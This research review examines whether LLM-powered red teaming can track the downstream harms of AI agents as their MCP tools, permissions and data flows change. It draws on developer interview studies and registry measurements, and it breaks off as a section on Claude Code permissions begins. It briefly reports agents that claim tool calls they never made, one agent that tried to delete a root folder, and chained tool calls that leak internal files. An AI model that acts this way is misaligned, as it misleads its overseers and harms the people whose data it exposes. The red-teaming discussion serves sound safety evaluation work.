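# Can LLM-powered red teaming track the downstream harms of AI agents as the agents change?

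## Agents, automated red teaming and downstream harm

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model (LLM) that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. To set up a meeting, for example, an agent can look through calendars, pick a time and send the invitations. Agents keep changing after release as developers add tools, widen permissions and connect new data sources. Red teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find out how it fails, and since 2022 researchers have used LLMs to do much of this work. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He et al., 2026), an interview study of IBM developers, left open whether such automated red teaming could help developers find the harms that agents cause beyond the product itself and track those harms as the agents change.

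### An office assistant and what changes it

Computer scientists have never settled on one definition of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions and treated agency as a matter of degree along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to change things in the environment), goal complexity and generality. Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, used similar criteria to choose the 30 widely used products they surveyed. Among other things, an agent had to manage at least three tool calls on its own and be able to write to a computer as well as read from it. Lee and colleagues use four agentic characteristics, each of which can change while a product is in use: autonomy, environment complexity, goal complexity and adaptability.

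Suppose a firm gives its office staff an assistant that reads emails and drafts replies for employees to send, reads and creates calendar appointments, and searches each employee's own folder. Autonomy is the extent to which the assistant acts without a person directing each step, so it would rise if the firm let the assistant send replies without approval. Environment complexity covers the tools, data sources and other systems the assistant deals with. Goal complexity runs from "find a free hour on Thursday" to "organise the client's visit", which takes many steps and lets early mistakes carry over into later ones. Adaptability is the ability to change course when something unexpected happens, for instance when another team has already booked the only meeting room. It makes the assistant harder to test because the same request can lead to different actions on two runs.

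The assistant can gain new abilities without any change to its language model. Suppose the firm adds a file-sharing tool. The assistant can now give an outsider access to a confidential file by itself, whereas previously the file could leave the firm only if an employee sent it. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a red-teaming system from Meta, describes such a tool by what it needs (an existing document, a recipient and an account with permission to change the sharing settings), what it does (the recipient gains access) and what harm could follow (the recipient had no right to see the document).

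An administrator might also widen the assistant's reading permission from the employee's own folder to the department's shared drive. The tool keeps its name and description, but a question about last spring's staff costs may now return named colleagues' salaries. A new data flow can be even harder to notice. If the firm links the assistant's meeting notes to a customer database run by an outside supplier, the assistant behaves as before, but a remark about someone's medical appointment ends up on the supplier's servers.

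Agents can also cause harm by combining tool calls that are each allowed. Jung and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email the week's report to the client contact in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, lists the files on the drive, exports one and sends it. The access rules allow each of these five calls, but together they send an internal report outside the company. With n tools there are n^k possible sequences of k calls. Ten tools give 100,000 sequences of five calls and eleven give 161,051, so adding one tool creates more than 60,000 sequences that nobody could have tested before. Most would be pointless or impossible to run, but nothing identifies the few that could cause harm.

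Many new tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. In the survey by Staufer and colleagues, 20 of the 30 agents support it. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the host as the application that the user sees, such as the office assistant. The tools sit on MCP servers, which may run on the same computer or belong to another company, and the host keeps a separate client, or connecting component, for each server. The client requests the server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The host merges these lists and passes them to the language model, which can then call any of the tools. Servers can change their lists at any time and can notify clients when they do. In the version of the standard that Model Context Protocol (2026) released on 28 July, clients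 choose which notices to subscribe to and may reuse a saved copy of the list for a period that the server sets. An assistant can therefore gain a tool because another company added it to a server, and the notice, if it arrives, does not trigger a safety test.

### How language models came to test other models

Red teams began in military war-gaming, where they thought like the enemy to expose the weak points of a plan. Cybersecurity later adopted the practice as simulated break-ins (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*). People did the early red teaming of language models by hand. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with chatbots and try to draw out harmful replies, which produced 38,961 attacks (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The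 researchers did not define "harmful". At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. About 80% of the attacks came from about 50 workers, so the findings depended heavily on what a few people thought to try.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind automated red teaming. One model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) decided which answers were offensive. In the simplest version, half a million questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 failures. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with a reward for provoking offensive replies. The rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" This repetition is a good reason to distrust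 a success rate reported without a measure of how varied the questions are. The researchers warned that biases in the question-writer and the classifier limit what the method can find, and offered it as a complement to manual testing.

For an agent the loop has the same skeleton, but the test must take in actions as well as text. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents, notes that an agent may claim to have used a tool that it never called, so its final answer is a poor guide to what happened. In the version that Jung and colleagues built, the loop runs as follows:

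1. A language model writes a scenario with three parts: an ordinary user request, a starting state of files, messages and accounts, and a target harm. For the office assistant, the request might be to share a project summary with a client. The starting state might include a salary table on the summary's last page, and the target harm would be a leak of sensitive information.
2. The target, which is the agent under test, receives the request without the target harm and works on it with simulated tools. The test software records every call and every change of state.
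3. A judge, usually another language model, reads the record and decides whether harm occurred. Jung and colleagues use two judges. Both must agree that a material harm happened, that the condition behind it is plausible and that the user's requests stayed harmless throughout.
4. The scenario-writing model revises its work. After a harmful run it swaps some of the tools for related ones, to see whether the same weakness turns up elsewhere. After a harmless run it looks for a step at which the agent got stuck and rebuilds the steps before it.

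Two numbers describe the outcome of such a campaign. The first, the harmful path rate (HPR), is the share of candidate scenarios that end in a confirmed harm. If the judges confirm harm in 20 of 250 scenarios, the HPR is 8%. A model wrote all 250 scenarios to bring harm about, so the HPR doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary request goes wrong.

Tool coverage is the share of the available tools that the agent used at least once across all the runs. An office assistant that used 9 of its 12 tools has a coverage of 75%. If a supplier then adds three tools, the old tests' coverage drops to 60%, which is a useful warning. There is no such warning when an existing tool gets wider permissions, because the number of tools stays the same and coverage doesn't change.

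### Product-proximate risk and downstream harm

A product-proximate risk threatens the product's own performance, adoption, compliance or sales. If an assistant keeps booking the wrong room, staff stop using it and its maker loses customers. A downstream harm falls on users, outsiders or society, and it need not make the product less useful or profitable. It may even result from the product working well. An assistant that can read every colleague's calendar will schedule meetings better, but the colleagues lose some privacy, and the firm may decide it needs one fewer secretary. The two categories overlap, since a leak of customer data hurts the customers and can also get the developer fined. But a developer who tracks only complaints and sales will notice booking errors long before job losses.

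Critics doubt that red teaming is suited to harms of the second sort. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that it has inherited a picture of threats in which a malicious person or an unexpected query breaks the system. They say this framing often sidelines structural harms, such as models that reinforce racial stereotypes or marginalise dialects, and favours risks that are easy to measure, relevant to regulation or already a public controversy. They take this criticism from earlier literature. Their own interviews with 22 people who build and evaluate red-teaming datasets support the narrower finding that the way practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user is.

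Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) had already made this complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, objecting that current efforts look for flaws in single models and miss what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) called for research into who makes red-teaming judgments and how.

Tests of agents answer part of this criticism. In the scenarios by Jung and colleagues, the user asks for something harmless, so the harm does not depend on a hostile user. Their list of ten harms is also fairly broad, and includes economic, reputational and psychological harm. But the judges can confirm only harm that appears in the record of a single run. For example, an employer might cut a secretary's job after thousands of runs in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and no single record would show the job loss.

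### Surfacing a harm and tracking it

Testers can surface a harm, or show that it can happen, with one reproducible leak, but tracking it requires measuring how its likelihood changes from version to version. A test without failures is harder to interpret, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence it provides. Suppose that 520 prompts produce no harmful reply. If the true harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, this result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, which barely shifts the odds between them. If the rate is either 1 in 100 or half that, the same result cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold. A modest test can therefore provide some evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones.

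Much red teaming has stopped at finding weaknesses. *Human-on-the-Bridge* describes it as "often episodic", meaning that a team finds weaknesses once and the next version may not face the same pressure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every successful attack into a regression test that each later deployment must pass before release. This catches the return of a known fault, but a scenario written before the assistant had the file-sharing tool doesn't test how the assistant uses it. Outsiders often have no safety results at all. Staufer and colleagues, whose survey closed at the end of 2025, found no published internal safety results for 25 of their 30 agents, and only four agents had safety documentation separate from the underlying model's.

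To track a downstream harm, automated red teaming has to meet four conditions:

1. The tests must reach the harm. A scenario has to supply the tools, permissions and data with which the harm can occur. If the simulated folder holds nothing about colleagues, no run will expose their salaries.
2. The judge must recognise the harm. Verdicts vary a good deal even between strong models. When Jung and colleagues accepted a verdict of harm from either of their two judges, where they normally required both, the HPR rose by 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the target. A judge that looks for broken rules may also pass over a disclosure that the rules permit and the person concerned would object to.
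3. Developers must repeat the tests when the agent changes, and that includes changes to tools, permissions and data flows as well as to the model. This costs money. Jung and colleagues list it as a limitation of their system that each new or modified tool calls for a fresh analysis of the tool and its links to the others.
4. Scores from different dates must be comparable. A harm rate, Kaur points out, depends on the model, the way testers provoke it, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling, so the number can move while the model stands still. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask that the two scores estimate quantities worth comparing, and that each be a valid measurement of its quantity. They give the example of a medical trial that sets three-year survival under one treatment against two-year survival under another.

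Adding tests to cover an agent's new abilities makes results harder to compare over time. An assistant with a new tool needs new scenarios, so if HPR rises from 8% in March to 14% in June, the increase may come from the assistant or from the changed tests.

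## What IBM developers see and overlook in their agents' risks

The idea of tracking downstream harms with automated red teaming comes from a study of the developers who would have to act on the results. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM published interviews with 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team. All had built agents for users and had dealt with those agents' risks in some way. The most common fields were customer support and information technology, with seven developers each.

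### How the interviews worked

The researchers based the interviews on the Security and Privacy Acceptance Framework, which originally explained why computer users do or don't follow security advice. Under the framework, people may fail to act on a harm because they don't know about it (awareness), see no reason to act (motivation) or lack the means (ability).

Each developer first filled in a questionnaire. It listed eight principles, such as fairness and accountability, and the developer picked the three that raised the most concern for the product. They then rated how relevant a handful of specific risks were under each principle. The researchers took these risks from the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that merges several earlier lists.

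In the hour-long interview, the developer described recent team discussions about the three principles, then ranked five risks that the researchers had drawn at random from those the developer had rated relevant. Finally, the developer did a bow-tie analysis, writing one risk in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The developer then added the controls the team had used against each cause and consequence. For example, an office assistant might email a confidential file to the wrong client because two contacts have similar names. A confirmation step before sending could prevent this. If the file were sent anyway, the firm might lose the client's trust, and being able to withdraw access to the file would limit the damage.

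### Which risks the developers named

The most common concern was inaccuracy, which 19 of the 35 developers raised because an agent's early mistakes carry over into later steps. Sixteen worried about actions that nobody could explain or trace, 14 about leaks of company or personal data, and 10 about attacks on the tools and databases their agents use. Some worries came from experience. One developer's security team had caught an agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder. These figures are counts of developers who brought up each topic, so they don't show how often each problem occurs or how much damage it does.

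When the developers explained their rankings, 14 referred to the quality of the agent's work, 13 to whether users would adopt it, 12 to failures after launch, 11 to regulation and nine to business goals. One put off dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust because that risk belonged much later on the product's road map. Some developers prioritized risks they did not know how to fix. One ranked leaks of proprietary data highly because the agent could leak it in so many unpredictable ways.

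The study's appendix lists the principles that each developer chose. Added up, the choices are lopsided:

| Principle | Developers who chose it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Performance and testing | 24 |
| Transparency and explainability | 20 |
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Privacy protection and security | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
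| Human-centred values | 2 |

The questionnaire did include job loss, but only under wellbeing, one of eight headings from which each developer picked three. Only three developers picked wellbeing. One of them had job loss among the five risks to rank, and it is fourth in that developer's list. The 32 who didn't pick wellbeing never rated job loss, so it could not appear in their rankings. The rankings therefore don't show that developers weighed job loss against inaccuracy and found it less important. They also can't distinguish a developer who would have picked wellbeing fourth from one who had never thought about it.

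### Data leaks and end-user privacy

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to end-user privacy than to product risks, although 18 of the 35 chose "privacy protection and security" and 14 talked about leaks. The questionnaire's wording explains much of this apparent mismatch. It listed three risks under that heading, all of them security failures: an agent might pass confidential information to a user, an agent might pass it to another tool, or an attacker might exploit the outside resources the agent relies on. The heading did not mention collecting too much personal data, keeping it too long or drawing unwelcome conclusions from it.

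The count of 14 also mixes intellectual property with personal information. Leaked source code hurts the company but may reveal nothing about any person. Developers could have commercial reasons for protecting personal data too. One prioritized keeping it away from outside tools because clients always worried about details such as ID numbers.

Protecting a company's or client's data means keeping it from people without permission to see it. But the people it describes may also object to how someone with permission uses it. Suppose a manager who is allowed to see the team's calendars asks the office assistant who has been least available this spring. The assistant counts the appointments and names a colleague who has been visiting a clinic every week. The manager has a useful answer, no data has left the firm, and the access rules allowed every step. Some of the IBM developers gave their agents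 the same permissions as the user, which would not have stopped this answer. Others masked sensitive details in the output, which would have stopped it only if someone had thought to treat a count of appointments as sensitive.

The developers could worry about leaks and still overlook much of what privacy means to the people the data describes. But the conclusion about end-user privacy is a little too strong, because a leak of customers' data harms those customers' privacy, whatever the developer's reason for wanting to prevent it.

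### Whether silence means a blind spot

Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries to show that developers and the public have different concerns. Job availability and privacy were among the respondents' top worries about AI. The comparison is uneven because the survey was about AI in general, while the interviews were about one product at a time. A developer may well fear that AI will cause unemployment and still not list it as a risk of a particular customer-support agent. The researchers accept that the developers may have known about these harms, but suggest that the usual ways of identifying risks focus on a product's usefulness, adoption and deployment, which leaves few occasions to raise other risks.

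The interviews had some of the same bias. The interviewer asked about risks the team had recently discussed, and the bow-tie exercise covered only a risk the team had already tried to reduce. The exercise included a question about who would suffer each consequence, so developers had at least one chance to mention outsiders. But the interviewer did not prompt them about particular harms. A direct question, such as whether anyone could lose a job because of the agent, would have distinguished developers who had never considered that harm from those who had considered it and set it aside.

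Some developers may also have hesitated to tell a colleague that their product was likely to replace staff. The interviewer and the three people who coded the transcripts worked for IBM at the time, although outside researchers helped develop the themes.

All 35 developers worked at one company with an AI ethics board and its own governance software, and all had experience reducing agents' risks. Lee and colleagues warn that they may therefore be unusually aware of risk. Less experienced developers may notice even fewer harms, but interviews at one firm cannot establish that. The interviews are good evidence of how these developers think about their products, but much weaker evidence of what developers in general do not know.

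### Independent developers in China

Another interview study from June 2026, *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, gives a partial check. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 Chinese developers about security and privacy. The developers build and release agents alone or in small groups, often through online communities, and only one had a background in security and privacy. The interviews don't show what they think about job loss. But when the researchers brought up specific attacks, 11 of the 28 had not heard of some of them, such as reverse-engineering a model, so if those 11 had not mentioned these attacks, it would have been because they didn't know about them.

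These developers had no managers or corporate clients to please, and they thought about their users a great deal. Sixteen saw themselves as their users' peers. Even so, they often judged privacy by whether people would adopt the product. One left out camera data because many users would have refused to adopt a product that used it. The developers also failed to act on risks they knew about. Fifteen acknowledged that data could leak, yet 13 admitted sending user data to outside services or storing it without encryption.

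Ten of the 28 shifted responsibility to others, such as the companies that provide the models and servers, and nine put off security and privacy work until their product had grown or faced a concrete threat. At IBM, 15 of the 35 described limited ownership of risks, usually because another team had built the component or because they thought the matter was outside their job. People working alone also shifted responsibility, so corporate bureaucracy can't be the whole reason. Both groups prioritized a working product, though their percentages are not comparable because the two studies asked small groups of volunteers different questions.

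### The two proposals and the open question

Lee and colleagues propose two ways to make developers more aware of downstream harms. The first is risk scanning, in which a language model suggests possible harms while a team is still designing its product. They want these tools to consider an agent's characteristics and data flows, so that the tools raise harms not directly linked to the product's usefulness. The second is simulated attacks. They cite existing systems that use language models to test agents for unsafe tool use, break-ins and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

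For the second proposal, the researchers leave to future work how automated red teaming could help developers find downstream harms and track them as an agent's autonomy, environment, goals and adaptability change. They did not build such a system or test one with the developers. They also do not specify which harms it should look for, how a judge would recognise them, or how often to repeat the tests. The attacks they cite are mostly security problems, which the IBM developers already worried about, so extending the method to job loss or unwelcome uses of personal data would be a big step.

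One difficulty is that somebody has to choose which harms to test for. If a developer never thinks about the colleagues in a user's calendar, a model that writes test scenarios from that developer's list of harms won't test for harm to them. Specialists don't reliably catch such omissions. Alvarado Garcia et al. found that the practitioners they interviewed rarely considered whom their red-teaming results would apply to, because they had never defined a target population.

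Risk scanning could suggest people and harms the developer has missed. Language models might also play the part of those people, but research on simulated users supports this only for finding harms. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) concludes that current simulations may be believable enough to suggest concerns for experts to follow up, but are not reliable enough to estimate numbers. In one test, real people disclosed more when they had explicit control over their information, while some of the simulations disclosed less. A simulated colleague might well object to the calendar answer, but the share of simulated colleagues who object is not a reliable measure of whether the assistant has become more intrusive since March.

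The IBM developers would have their own reasons to doubt the results of automated red teaming. Ten of the 35 struggled to assess their agents' risks at all, and one who worked on a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Seventeen worried that controls built on language models were inconsistent. One described adding such a control as "introducing another point of failure". Automated red teaming also relies on language models' judgments, so it has both problems.

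### Whether seeing a harm leads to a fix

No published study seems to have given developers the results of LLM-powered red teaming and measured what they then noticed or fixed. In the nearest experiment, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" is short for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 29 practitioners to look for harms in their own AI projects. The practitioners first worked without help, then did a similar task after reading two stories, written by a language model, about harms their own system might cause. Some read plain stories, while others read "sticky" ones, which a longer process had made concrete, severe and surprising. In one such story, a maintenance system keeps delaying repairs to a little-used lift until it breaks down with a disabled employee inside.

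Readers of plain stories spent an average of 7.5 minutes on the first task and 8.3 on the second, while readers of sticky stories went from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes. Readers of sticky stories also added an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 for readers of plain stories. Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice may explain some of the change within each group, but not the difference between the groups. The result suggests that giving developers many machine-written warnings will achieve little if the warnings are bland.

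There is much less evidence that the stories changed any products. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. All six who had read sticky stories described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on training data, while none of the three who had read plain stories reported any. This is only weak evidence, because so few replied and those who had made changes may have been more likely to answer. A red-team record might persuade developers better than a story because it shows what their own agent did in a test. But a story can describe how a harm develops over the months after launch, which a record of a single run can't.

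Developers who find a harm may also lack the power to fix it. In *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that helps developers without privacy training find and reduce privacy risks, which the lead author of the IBM study had earlier worked on. They had 24 practitioners use it and 13 privacy experts review the results. On a six-point scale, the experts rated the risks 4.58 on average for relevance and the proposed remedies 3.86 for effectiveness. In interviews afterwards, one participant said developers could point out privacy risks, but leadership would decide whether to release the feature anyway. Another expected developers to keep such reports from their leaders for fear of getting into trouble over what they had missed. The participants were assessing imaginary products, so these are predictions about their workplaces, but they fit what the IBM developers described.

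Security researchers have more direct evidence of what happens after someone reports a problem. *Exposed by Design* (2026) covers 68 security warnings that its authors produced about MCP servers over about ten weeks. In early observations, some individual developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours, others didn't answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running in public. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 known flaws in 45 servers and found that maintainers generally responded slowly and inadequately. In one server, which converts web pages to text, attackers could use the agent to reach private pages on the server's own network. A contributor added a filter, but a user then pointed out that attackers could get around it.

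Maintainers tend to agree that a security flaw is a fault, but a product that causes downstream harm may be doing what its buyers want. To fix the calendar problem, a developer would have to stop the assistant from summarising colleagues' appointments, and the manager would lose a useful feature. Twelve of the 35 IBM developers said that reducing risk could make their agents perform worse, and 22 described the engineering cost of adding and maintaining controls. The colleague who visits the clinic would benefit from the fix but is not the customer and has no say over the developer's deadlines.

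Even a developer who wants to fix a harm may not control its source. One IBM team relied on a tool in which another team had introduced a vulnerability. The team relying on the tool already knew about the flaw, so another red-team report would have added nothing to what they knew. They had to find a way around it because the other team did not consider it a priority.

Test results could still plausibly affect developers' motivation. According to Lee and colleagues, risk reduction often loses out because its drawbacks are tangible and its benefits abstract. A record of the assistant naming the colleague makes the benefit easier to see. And since some developers prioritized risks they did not know how to control, a test that reproduced the harm in several unexpected ways might lead them to give it higher priority. But Lee and colleagues suggest red teaming only as a remedy for poor awareness.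 For motivation, they suggest collections of good design examples and exercises that build empathy with the people affected, and they add that these work only when leaders treat risk reduction as being as important as commercial goals.

Who receives the test results may therefore matter as much as how good the tests are. If only the team that built the assistant sees them, the calendar problem is known only to people who would have to do the extra work and might take the blame. A manager who can delay a release could require a fix, but would first have to decide that protecting the colleague's privacy was worth losing the feature.

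## How fast tools and permissions change after release

A manager who approves a release relies on tests of the assistant as it was when tested. How long those tests stay useful depends on how often the assistant's parts change afterwards. Several researchers have measured how often the tools that agents reach through MCP change. For permissions, Anthropic has published detailed figures on how much freedom people give Claude Code, its coding agent.

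### Three months of the official registry

The official MCP registry is a public directory of servers. Each record holds a server's name, a description of at most 100 characters, a version number and details of where to find the software. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 copies of the registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Over those 89 days, the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers, and 19,099 different names appeared at some point.

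For every copy, Bharti calculated one hash of each server's whole record and another of its description. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing a single character produces a different code. A different hash therefore shows that a record has changed, but not whether the change matters, since even a new version number changes the hash of the whole record.

On average, 11.9% of the records changed within 30 days. The figure was fairly steady across three non-overlapping periods, at 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. Descriptions changed much less often, at 3.3% in 30 days.

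Compounding the daily rate of change greatly overestimates the monthly figure, because the same few servers change repeatedly. On a typical day, 1.465% of records changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, 1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30, or 35.8%, would have changed after 30 days, which is three times what Bharti measured. In a registry of 100 servers where the same one changes every day and the others never do, only one server will have changed after 30 days, while compounding the 1% daily rate would give 26.

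Changes in the real registry are also concentrated in a minority of servers, though less so. Among the 18,748 servers that Bharti observed often enough to count, 4,652 changed at least once and the other three-quarters never did. The busiest 5% accounted for 61% of the 15,805 changes.

An agent's developer cares less about the whole registry than about the few servers the agent uses. Suppose the office assistant uses ten typical servers that change independently. Each has a 0.881 chance of keeping the same record for a month, so the chance that all ten do is 0.881^10, or about 28%, and the chance that at least one record changes is about 72%. Multiplying the probabilities works here because they are for ten different servers, not for thirty successive days on the same servers.

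The developer can get a better estimate than this average by looking at each server's history. Among the servers listed from the beginning, 31.2% of those whose records had changed by 29 June changed again in the following month, compared with 4.4% of those that had stayed the same. At these rates, an assistant that uses ten servers with unchanged records has a 36% chance of at least one change in a month, and one that uses ten servers with changed records is almost certain to see one. The rate of change also fell by about two-thirds in a group of servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, so an assistant that relies on newly published servers needs more frequent checks.

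A single change can also be large. One server's stated tool count went from 8 to 27 in a day. Across the 861 servers whose descriptions gave a tool count, there were 248 increases and 17 decreases over the 89 days. Publishers reported these counts themselves, and nobody checked them against the servers.

### Choosing which servers to check again

A reviewer cannot reread every description every day, but could save time by returning to the servers that changed most in the past. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes in the first 44 or 60 days and then checking which ones changed later. The top 5% of the ranking contained about 27% of the already listed servers whose records later changed. When Bharti repeated the test for changes to descriptions, the part a reviewer would have read, the top 5% contained only about 20% of the servers that changed.

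Past changes predict future ones quite well, but the ranking does poorly because only about 5% of servers had rewritten their descriptions before. Those servers had a 13.8% chance of doing so again in the next period, against 2.8% for the others. In a group of 1,000 servers, about 7 of the 50 with a previous rewrite would change their descriptions again, and about 27 of the other 950 would do so for the first time. Rechecking only the 50 would catch about 7 of the 34 changes, or about 20%. Rechecking more servers adds little, because the rest have no history to rank them by.

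The ranking also leaves out servers that join the registry later. These made up about half of all servers whose descriptions changed, so the top 5% of the ranking contained only about 10% of that total.

Bharti recommends content-binding instead. The reviewer stores each verdict with a hash of the exact text it applies to, and reviews the text again as soon as the hash changes. A computer can compare all the hashes every day, so the reviewer only has to read the changed descriptions. By July, about 39 descriptions a day were changing across the registry. Bharti would also have the reviewer go through everything at a fixed interval, to catch new servers and anything else that was missed. Doing this weekly would mean about 2,700 reviews a day, and doing it monthly about 630.

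Expiry dates are a poor substitute for hashes in detecting when a registry description has changed. Bharti runs a scanner that uses a language model to judge these descriptions. Of its 18,543 current verdicts, 747 applied to text that was no longer in the registry, and only 13 of those had passed their expiry date. About half of the 747 had been out of date from the start because the scanner had worked from an old copy of the registry. Red teamers could make the same mistake by testing an agent on a simulated tool built from last month's definition.

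### Changes that a registry description doesn't show

Bharti's figures are limited because an agent doesn't choose its tools by reading the registry. Its client gets the list of tools from the server, and the server's owner can change that list without touching the registry. For example, the office assistant's file-sharing server could keep the same one-line registry description, and therefore the same hash, while its sharing tool starts to create links that anyone can open. A developer could instead hash the list of tools that the client receives, but Bharti's data don't show how often those lists change.

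*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), published in September, is a census of the same registry. It covers 21,643 servers and the records of every version they had released since September 2025. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. Kraishan counts a change as silent if the server's description or destination changes but its identifiers stay the same, and 40.6% of the 8,900 servers had made at least one silent change. Rewritten descriptions account for most of that figure, and a rewrite can be as small as a corrected spelling.

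But 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host. An agent that uses one of these servers under its old name may now be sending data to a machine that nobody at the firm has approved. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

These percentages leave out the 12,743 servers that had released only one version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers had changed and 1.7% had moved host. Each silent change came with a new version, so a developer who watched version numbers would have known that something had changed, but not what, because none of the 72,606 version records includes the definitions of a server's tools.

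A developer might still use silent changes to decide which servers to test first, because servers with a silent change had about three times the odds of a serious warning from Kraishan's code scanner. However, only 56% of the scanner's warnings were right in a hand-checked sample, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the size of a server's code, which strongly predicts warnings.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, collected 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers and compared the tools in each server's first version with those in its latest. Publishers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%.

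Liu and colleagues also checked a separate group of online servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites Padilla's audit of 414 internet-facing servers, in which 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Only 133 servers were missing from the official registry at the end of Bharti's 89 days, but a server can stay listed long after it has stopped working.

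To measure how changed tools affect agents, Liu and colleagues had language models make realistic updates to 123 servers, then gave agents the same tasks on the old and new versions. Task performance fell by 13.7% with GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. New and modified tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made little difference. These were task failures rather than harms, but they complicate red teaming. After an update, the office assistant might leak fewer files simply because it can no longer work out how to share them.

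### Tools that change under the same version number

Fixing the version of every server an agent uses may not stop the agent's tools from changing. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same set of requests to 59 tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks and recorded the answers. Seven tools gave answers that differed by more than their normal variation, although no server's recorded version changed.

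For four of the seven tools, the change came from an online service behind the tool. Three of these report the weather, so their answers should change. The fourth recommends pages of technical documentation. Its answers moved further from the originals until, after 55 days, they differed as much as the researchers' measure allows. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers at the same version. Their new answers were all error messages, which came from a supporting library whose version was not fixed.

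None of the seven changes was dangerous in itself, but they show that pinning a tool's version number does not stop its behaviour from changing. A developer who compares only version numbers will therefore miss some changes.

Chen and colleagues left another case out of their count because the server did not cause it. After someone renamed a folder on the researchers' own computer, a file tool began to list a second folder that it was allowed to open. A security researcher would treat this as a measurement error, but the change matters to someone testing whether the office assistant can reach colleagues' files. That tester could not detect it from the server's code or version number.

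Repeating old requests can also miss changes. A tool would pass if it gave the right answer while secretly copying the user's messages elsewhere, or if none of the requests reached the part of the tool that changed. When Chen and colleagues applied a fixed pass-or-fail rule to their last set of recordings, it rejected only three of the seven changed tools, partly because they had recorded just one request for some of the others.

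In a test with a working agent, the researchers replaced some of its tools with imitations that had the same descriptions but returned false values. The method reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted data from 15 of 16 to nine. The agent succeeded at the same rate with or without the method, so a developer who tracked only completed tasks would not have noticed the corruption.

The published rates of change look inconsistent until one compares what each of them covers:

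| Study | What the researchers compared | Period | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharti | Whole registry records | 30 days | 11.9% |
| Bharti | Registry descriptions | 30 days | 3.3% |
| Kraishan | Descriptions, packages and addresses of servers with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools in the first versions of 515 servers | First version to latest | 54.6% |
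| Chen and colleagues | Answers from 59 tools at fixed versions | 11 weeks | 11.9% |

The two 11.9% figures match by coincidence. Kraishan's figure is much higher than Bharti's because it covers a longer period and leaves out every server that never released a second version. Liu and colleagues counted tools over entire release histories, and one server can have several tools. Red teamers would most like to know how often the tool definitions that agents receive change in a month, and none of these studies measured that across the registry.

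Users are unlikely to hear when a tool changes. Servers can notify a client that their tools have changed, but current clients don't pass a warning on to users when a tool's definition changes, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems. One proposal would let clients fix a tool to a hash of its definition. The MCP standard did not yet include this on 1 May 2026, according to *ADR-004*, a design note from MCP Hangar, a project that monitors traffic between agents and servers.

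### How users of Claude Code loosened its permissions

The tools people choose have become more powerful as well. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools and estimated their use from downloads. "Action" tools, which change something instead of only reading or analysing it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The harm such a tool can do depends heavily on whether a person has to approve each action.

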